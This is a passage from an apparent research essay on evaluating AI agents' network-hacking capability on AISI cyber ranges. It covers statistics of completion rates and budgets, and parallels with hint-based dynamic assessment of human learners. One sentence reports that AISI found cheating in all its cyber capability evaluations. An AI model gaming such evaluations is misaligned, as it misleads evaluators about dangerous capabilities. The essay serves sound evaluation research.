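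An average of 16 completed steps is consistent with any completion rate from 0% to 50% if we assume nothing about the steps. The rate would be 0% if every run stopped after step 16, perhaps at a crux step, and 50% if half the runs finished and the other half completed nothing.

Early progress can be just as misleading. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. AISI notes that these progress curves can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or because it couldn't keep up a long plan.

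### What the token budget does

Agents on the range keep trying after a failure. Suppose instead that each try at a step costs 1 million tokens and succeeds 16% of the time, and that the agent retries until its 100 million tokens run out. It gets 100 tries and completes 16 steps on average, the same as Opus 4.6. To finish the range, it needs 32 successes within those 100 tries, which happens about once in 18,000 runs. With twice as many tokens, it would finish the range in about half its runs.

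An average of 16 steps can therefore imply a completion rate of 22% if failures end the runs, or 1 in 18,000 if the budget does. Mythos Preview fits neither account well. If only the budget limited it, its average of 22 steps would imply a completion rate of about 1%, far below the 3 in 10 that AISI measured. Its runs must have differed from one another more than the budget-only model allows, for example because some found a good approach early.

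AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit and expects it to do better with more tokens. AISI has also found that raising token limits changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

### How many runs are behind each figure

The main results come from ten runs per model, but some comparisons use fewer. AISI's chart of progress on The Last Ones includes 15 runs each for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex up to 10 million tokens, but only five each up to 100 million. Two older models had at most 10 million tokens. If all five runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the completion rate is 45%. If all ten fail, it is 26%.

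Apart from Mythos Preview, six models on that chart had runs at the full budget, and all 40 of those runs failed. Each model has its own success rate, so these failures don't bound any one model's rate as tightly as 40 failures by that model would.

The success rates are equally uncertain. For 3 completions in 10 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same completion rate, a gap at least as large as that between 3 and 6 completions would appear 37% of the time. GPT-5.5's rise from 2 to 3 completions is a difference of one run.

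Ten runs are also too few to distinguish between the explanations for Opus 4.6's average. Three more runs would have cost about $255 at AISI's figure of roughly $85 per run and, if all had failed, would have ruled out a 22% completion rate at the 5% level. Lowering the upper bound on the completion rate to 1% would take about 300 failures and cost $25,500.

### Why seven steps were harder than 32

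AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, has only seven steps, but models solved it later than the first. It includes industrial equipment as well as ordinary office computers. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did too. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it hadn't reached them. An evaluator would have needed to start the model from prepared states at the later steps to find out.

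The newer Mythos checkpoint was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. Its 60% completion rate on The Last Ones corresponds to a 98.4% success rate per step if the steps are equally hard. At that rate, it would have finished the seven-step Cooling Tower range 89% of the time. Steps on the two ranges are clearly not comparable, so an evaluator can't use the success rate per step on one task to predict success on another.

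The time an expert would need was not a reliable guide either. AISI also tests separate hacking skills on shorter tasks, six of which it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, it finished only 3 of 10 runs with 40 times as many tokens. If the failure rate per minute of expert time were constant, success would not drop so sharply between tasks of 8 to 12 hours and one of 20 hours.

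### The hardest range

Zero Energy is much better protected than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy's design went through a security review. AISI planted no route through it, so an evaluator can't list the steps in advance but could count the machines or accounts the agent controls.

In the December 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run.

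Eleven successes in 11 runs give a 95% lower bound of 76% on the success rate, and 12 in 12 give 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs, the true success rates could have been as close as about 20% and 80%, or as far apart as zero and nearly 100%.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. The head start worked like an unintended prepared state, so the success rate from the planned starting point could be lower. The result also doesn't show how the models would do against a company that notices an intruder and responds.

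Some successes on the other ranges may also need checking, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### No forecast to check

This series would be a much better test of milestone estimates if AISI had published an estimated success rate for each range before any model completed it. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". That expectation is hard to score because it has no date or probability.

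In February 2026, AISI used its separate skill tasks to estimate internally that the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. It left out the ranges because it had only two of them at the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend within a few months.

The series shows that a model can average half the steps and complete no runs only a few months before a newer model finishes more than half its runs. Because the models changed between tests, we can't infer Opus 4.6's own completion rate from the series, or whether a model that stalls halfway through some other task is equally close to finishing it.

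AISI could still run the direct test described earlier, in which evaluators publish an estimate before any full run, on The Last Ones with a cheap model. AISI estimates that a full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on this range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, costs $1.19 at advertised prices, so 3,000 full runs would cost about $3,600. If the milestone estimate were 1 in 100, the evaluators should see about 30 completions. If they saw none, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 1 in 1,000, and the estimate would be at least ten times too high.

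## What testing people with hints has shown

Educational psychologists have asked since the 1920s and 1930s whether a person's performance with help predicts their performance alone. Unlike evaluators of AI agents, they can test the same person again later without help and compare the results, and they have done this with thousands of learners.

### The zone of proximal development

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, introduced the idea behind most of this research, the zone of proximal development. This is the range of problems that a learner can't yet solve alone but can solve with help from a teacher or a more knowledgeable peer. Vygotsky described two children who both solve problems alone at the level of an eight-year-old. With help, one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other that of a nine-year-old. He expected them to do differently at school, because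 children soon do alone what they can now do with help.

An ordinary test, which researchers in this field call a static test, gives the two children the same score. Dynamic assessment tries to measure the difference between them. According to Doerfler, Golke and Artelt (2009), it examines performance without help and with guidance, which often comes from a computer.

Resing (2013) notes in *Dynamic Testing and Individualizing Instructions* that criticism of IQ tests helped to stimulate the research. The main complaint is that a static test measures skills people already have, which depend partly on their schooling and upbringing, when the tester often wants to know what they could learn. In *Dynamic Testing*, Hahm summarises this argument from an influential 1998 review by Elena Grigorenko and Robert Sternberg. Static tests also offer little practice or feedback beforehand, so a child may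 fail because they misunderstood the instructions, much like the agent in the earlier example.

### Teaching between tests and prompting during one

In one type of dynamic assessment, an examiner tests people, teaches them and then retests them. Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli psychologist, let the examiner teach freely and adapt to each child. The American psychologist Milton Budoff gave every child the same training on a set of puzzles and measured how much their scores rose.

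Campione and Brown (1985), in *Dynamic assessment*, put the help inside the test instead. In their graduated prompts procedure, the examiner gives a series of prewritten hints, each more explicit than the last, until the learner solves the problem. The score is the number of hints the learner needed. An invented example uses the number series 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 9 and asks what comes next:

| Prompt | What the examiner tells the learner | Score if the learner then solves it |
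|---|---|---|
| None | Only the problem | 0 |
| 1 | Look at every second number | 1 |
| 2 | The first, third and fifth numbers are 2, 4 and 6 | 2 |
| 3 | These numbers go up by 2 each time | 3 |
| 4 | The next number is 8 | 4 |

This resembles the hint ladders for AI agents, except that the learner hears all the prompts in one sitting and may remember them in the next problem. The score ranks learners, but whoever writes the prompts decides how much each one reveals, so needing two prompts instead of one doesn't mean a learner is twice as far from the solution.

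Campione, Brown and their colleagues tried to predict how much students would gain between a test before some instruction and a test after it. Feng and Heffernan report in *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System* that these gains had a correlation of 0.45 with static ability scores and 0.60 with hint scores. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in gains that each score explains, which is 20% for static ability scores and 36% for hint scores. But a gain over a short course is a much narrower outcome than a school exam taken months later.

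### How much dynamic tests add

Grigorenko and Sternberg were enthusiastic about dynamic testing in their 1998 review, and later argued that it measures the ability to learn more accurately than static tests do. But Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies in 2008 and found that dynamic and static scores had similar correlations with later achievement. When researchers used both scores together, the dynamic scores explained some variation that the static scores missed, in mathematics, reading, writing and nonverbal reasoning.

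Dixon reviewed studies of reading to see how large this extra contribution is. The table shows the additional share of the variation in children's later scores that dynamic tests explained after the researchers had accounted for static tests.

| Later skill | Dynamic test | Additional variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Word reading accuracy | Several kinds | 1% to 21% |
| Word reading fluency | Several kinds | Typically 1% to 9% |
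| Reading comprehension | Using the parts of words to work out meaning | 4% to 33.4% |
| Reading comprehension | Sounding out words (one test) | 1% |
| Reading made-up words | Learning new pairs of items (one task) | 6% |

These ranges are wide partly because the amount a dynamic test adds depends on what the researchers already know about each child. It adds more to one short static test than to a long series of them.

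Explaining an extra 5% of the variation in later scores improves predictions only slightly. If static tests explain 40% of the variation and dynamic tests raise that to 45%, the typical prediction error shrinks by about 4%. An extra 21% would shrink it by about a fifth.

Dynamic tests seem most useful for children who score close to zero on static ones. Wood (2022) points out that static tests of early literacy are prone to floor effects, in which many children get almost nothing right and their scores barely differ. In a meta-analysis of 35 studies, dynamic tests of word reading had an average correlation of 0.49 with other word reading measures. They worked better for children aged 4 to 7 than for those aged 8 or 9, which fits this explanation because older children have usually had more time to learn to read. This is the most relevant result for agents because an all-zero record is also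 a floor effect.

Researchers often recommend dynamic tests for children who grow up with another language or culture, because static tests can underestimate their abilities. The evidence is limited because none of the studies in Dixon's review explicitly examined whether the tests were valid for these children, and the meta-analysis included few studies of bilingual children.

### Hints in a computer tutor

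A computer can give every learner the same hints and record each request. ASSISTments is an online tutor that gives students mathematics problems. When a student has trouble with a problem, the system breaks it into smaller questions, usually three to five, and shows hints on request.

Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger (2009), in *Addressing The Assessment Challenge In An Online System*, used these records to predict scores on the state mathematics test. Measures of help, such as the numbers of hints and attempts, were significantly better predictors than the students' answers to the main problems. But the comparison was unfair because students who get help spend longer on each problem, so the help measures drew on more testing time.

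Feng and Heffernan later repeated the comparison with equal time. They used records of eighth-grade students in Massachusetts from two school years to build two data sets for each student. One contained 40 minutes of work on main problems only, and the other contained 40 minutes of all work, including the smaller questions and hints. If a student spent one minute on a problem, got it wrong and then spent four minutes working through it with help, this counted as one minute in the first data set and five in the second.

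| School year | Students | Main problems finished, without help data | Main problems finished, with help data | Variation explained, without help data | Variation explained, with help data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 628 | 22 | 11 | 17.4% | 24.0% |
| 2005–06 | 764 | 31 | 13 | 37.7% | 42.6% |

The help data predicted state test scores better in both years, although they covered at most half as many main problems. The advantage was small. When Feng and Heffernan fitted the formulas on part of the 2004–05 data and tested them on the rest, the average error was 8.7 points with the help data and 9.0 points without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

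Hints also contributed less to the predicted score than the students' answers to the smaller questions did. In the 2004–05 formula, an extra hint per question lowered the predicted score by 2.6 points, whereas getting all the smaller questions right instead of none raised it by 16.3. The following year's formula added the number of attempts and dropped the number of hints. The most useful information therefore came from which parts of a problem a student could do, which is closer to an agent's success rates at each stage than to the amount of help it receives.

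Both data sets came from students who were using the tutor, so even the students in the data set without help had received help between problems and may have learned from it. The comparison therefore wasn't quite a test of static against dynamic assessment.

### Ability and the habit of asking

Feng and Heffernan added up hints in a simple formula. Psychologists who want to measure ability more precisely often use item response theory, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a right answer is

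P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

where θ is the person's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and α, the discrimination, is how sharply the probability rises with ability. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With α = 1, someone one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and someone six units below it has a chance of about 1 in 400.

How to include hints depends on who decides to give them. Bolsinova, Deonovic and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling hint use and response accuracy in learning environments*, explain that when a hint is given automatically after a wrong answer, the fact that it was given adds no information beyond the wrong answer. The researcher can then score the question with partial credit, for example 3 points for a right answer without hints, 2 after one hint, 1 after two and 0 for no right answer. Graduated prompts fit this pattern. Navarro, Mourgues-Codern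 and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Curriculum-Based Dynamic Assessment in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, combined them with item response theory in a computerised reading test that adapts to the child.

A hint on demand is harder to interpret because the learner chooses whether to ask. People who ask may know less, be cautious, or want to finish quickly. Bolsinova, Deonovic and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of Ability in Adaptive Learning and Assessment Systems*, studied this choice with data from Duolingo, a language-learning app. The main data set contained 3,845 Portuguese speakers translating 99 English sentences. Learners could hover over any word to see its translation, which counted as using a hint.

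Each answer is right or wrong, with or without a hint, which gives four outcomes. The model that fit best on two of the three measures gave full credit for a right answer without a hint, partial credit for a right answer with one, and nothing for a wrong answer. It also had a separate number for each learner's tendency to use hints. Abler learners were slightly more likely to use hints, but the correlation between this tendency and ability was only 0.13.

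On an average question, a learner one standard deviation higher in the tendency to use hints had about 8.6 times the odds of using one, other things being equal. By comparison, a one standard deviation increase in ability raised the odds of a right answer without a hint by a factor of only about 1.9. The number of hints a person requests therefore mostly reflects habit. Treating every hinted answer as wrong would have lowered the ability scores of people who simply liked to check.

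Other studies of tutors show that hint use depends on more than ability. In research that Bolsinova and colleagues summarise, 72% of learners didn't follow sensible rules for seeking help, and many used hints to get the answer instead of learning. *Item response theory-based gaming detection* (Huang, Dang and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier findings that this kind of gaming was more common in lessons that were abstract, ambiguous or unclear.

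How much credit a hinted answer should get is also unsettled. In the 2018 analysis, which used fewer learners and sentences from the same course and month, the best model gave more credit for a wrong answer without a hint than for a right answer with one. The researchers had no outside measure, such as a standard language exam, to show which scoring rule best matched the learners' real ability.

### From hinted to unaided success in the Duolingo data

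The simplest model in the 2022 study converts success rates with hints into success rates without them, as an evaluator would want. It gives each sentence one difficulty, which applies with and without hints, and implies that the odds of a right answer without a hint are the cube of the odds with one. A learner who is right 9% of the time with a hint (odds of 1 to 10) would be right about 1 time in 1,000 without one.

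The Duolingo data contradicted this model. When researchers estimated each sentence's difficulty separately from answers with and without hints, the two estimates didn't match, and a model with extra parameters for each sentence predicted new data better. The cube rule also gives odd results for easy sentences. If a learner is right 67% of the time with a hint, the rule gives 89% without one. This happens because the model describes people who chose whether to use a hint, not the effect of giving them one.

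Once each question has its own parameters, researchers can no longer calculate the unaided success rate from the hinted one. To estimate how the two rates are related, they need some correct answers given without hints, and they have none if every unaided attempt failed.

Another model in the study treated ability with hints and ability without them as separate. Their correlation was 0.69, so one explained about half of the variation in the other. That is strong for educational data, but the hints were mild (they gave the meaning of a word), and a correlation of this size still leaves plenty of learners who do well with hints and badly without them.

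### Objections to dynamic tests

Critics argue that the result of a dynamic test depends on the examiner. Two examiners who teach freely, as in Feuerstein's method, will help the same child differently and may reach different conclusions. Fixed prompts and computers reduce this problem but may reveal less of what a child could do. In an early comparison, children given flexible help did better on a transfer task than children given graduated prompts, and differences in training time didn't explain the gap. According to *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, dynamic tests remain hard to standardise, especially in how the examiner gives feedback.

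Hints also teach, so a learner's ability changes during the test. In *Measuring student learning with item response theory*, Lee compared students' first and second attempts at questions in a physics tutor. Using hints or feedback raised their measured skill by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and by 1.9 when they asked for a hint before trying the question. Students who got a question wrong and tried again without help performed 1.0 standard deviation below what their general skill implied.

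Lee attributes this drop to an "item-wrong bias". A student who has just failed a question probably finds it harder than others of the same ability do. If one standard deviation equals one unit in the formula above and α is 1, a student with a 50% chance on a typical question would have a 27% chance on a second attempt at the one they failed.

Defenders of dynamic testing reply that they want to measure learning during the test. The ASSISTments results support them on prediction, because the data with hints predicted the state test at least as well as the data without hints. Bolsinova and colleagues are more cautious about their own models, which assume that ability stays constant even though the people are learning a language. They suggest that the small positive link between ability and hint use may exist because people who ask for more hints learn more.

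A third objection concerns gain scores, the difference between the tests before and after teaching. Each test has some random error, and subtracting one from the other combines the errors while removing most of what the tests have in common. If both tests have the same spread of scores and the same reliability ρ (the share of variation that reflects real differences between people), and their correlation is r, then the reliability of the gain is

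(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the gain from one to the other has a reliability of only 0.5, so half of the variation in gains is noise. Researchers can avoid this by predicting later performance from both test scores instead of from their difference, or by counting prompts, which requires no subtraction.

*Dynamic assessment* (Elliott, Resing and Beckmann, 2018) concludes that the approach seems most useful for guiding teaching, rather than for predicting performance or classifying children. But *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* reports little evidence that using the results to guide teaching benefits students.

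### Applying the results to agents

The studies of people support using hints to compare agents that all fail without them, because dynamic tests, which include help, were most informative where static (unaided) scores were near zero. The Duolingo results also suggest that the evaluator, not the agent, should decide when to give a hint. Evaluators can start each run of an agent with no memory of earlier hints, which educators can't do with a child.

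These studies measure how well one set of scores correlates with another across many learners. None of them estimates a probability of success on one task. Dividing every student's later score by a thousand wouldn't change the correlation with hint counts, so hint counts could rank a group of agents perfectly whether their unaided success rates ran from 1% to 50% or from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000.

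A state test score also combines answers to many questions, so the peculiarities of single questions largely cancel out. But an evaluator of a dangerous task is interested in one long problem, where a single missing idea can decide the result. Lee's item-wrong bias is a small version of this effect, since predictions based on general skill were too high for the question a student had just failed.

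Item response theory gives a success probability for a single question, even when that probability is tiny, but estimates far from the data depend heavily on the discrimination α. An agent whose ability is six units below a task's difficulty would succeed about once in 120 attempts if α were 0.8 and once in 1,300 if it were 1.2. The evaluator would also need to know the task's difficulty, and if no agent or person has ever solved the task unaided, the data set no upper limit on it.

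Vygotsky's prediction was about how a child develops, so it does not directly apply to a model whose weights stay fixed. A child who solves a problem with a hint today may remember the method next month. For an agent, the closest equivalent to that development is a later model from the same developer, which is more like a different pupil.

Researchers could still examine how much hint scores add to ordinary ones, as Dixon's review did for reading. They would record how much help each of many models needs on tasks it fails, and later measure unaided success on similar tasks with enough runs to get a rate. The hint scores would be useful if adding them to general benchmark scores improved the prediction. Detecting a 5% addition to a baseline of 40%, as in the example above, would take about 90 models for an 80% chance of a significant result. The RangeFactory experiments compared four models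 at three levels of help.
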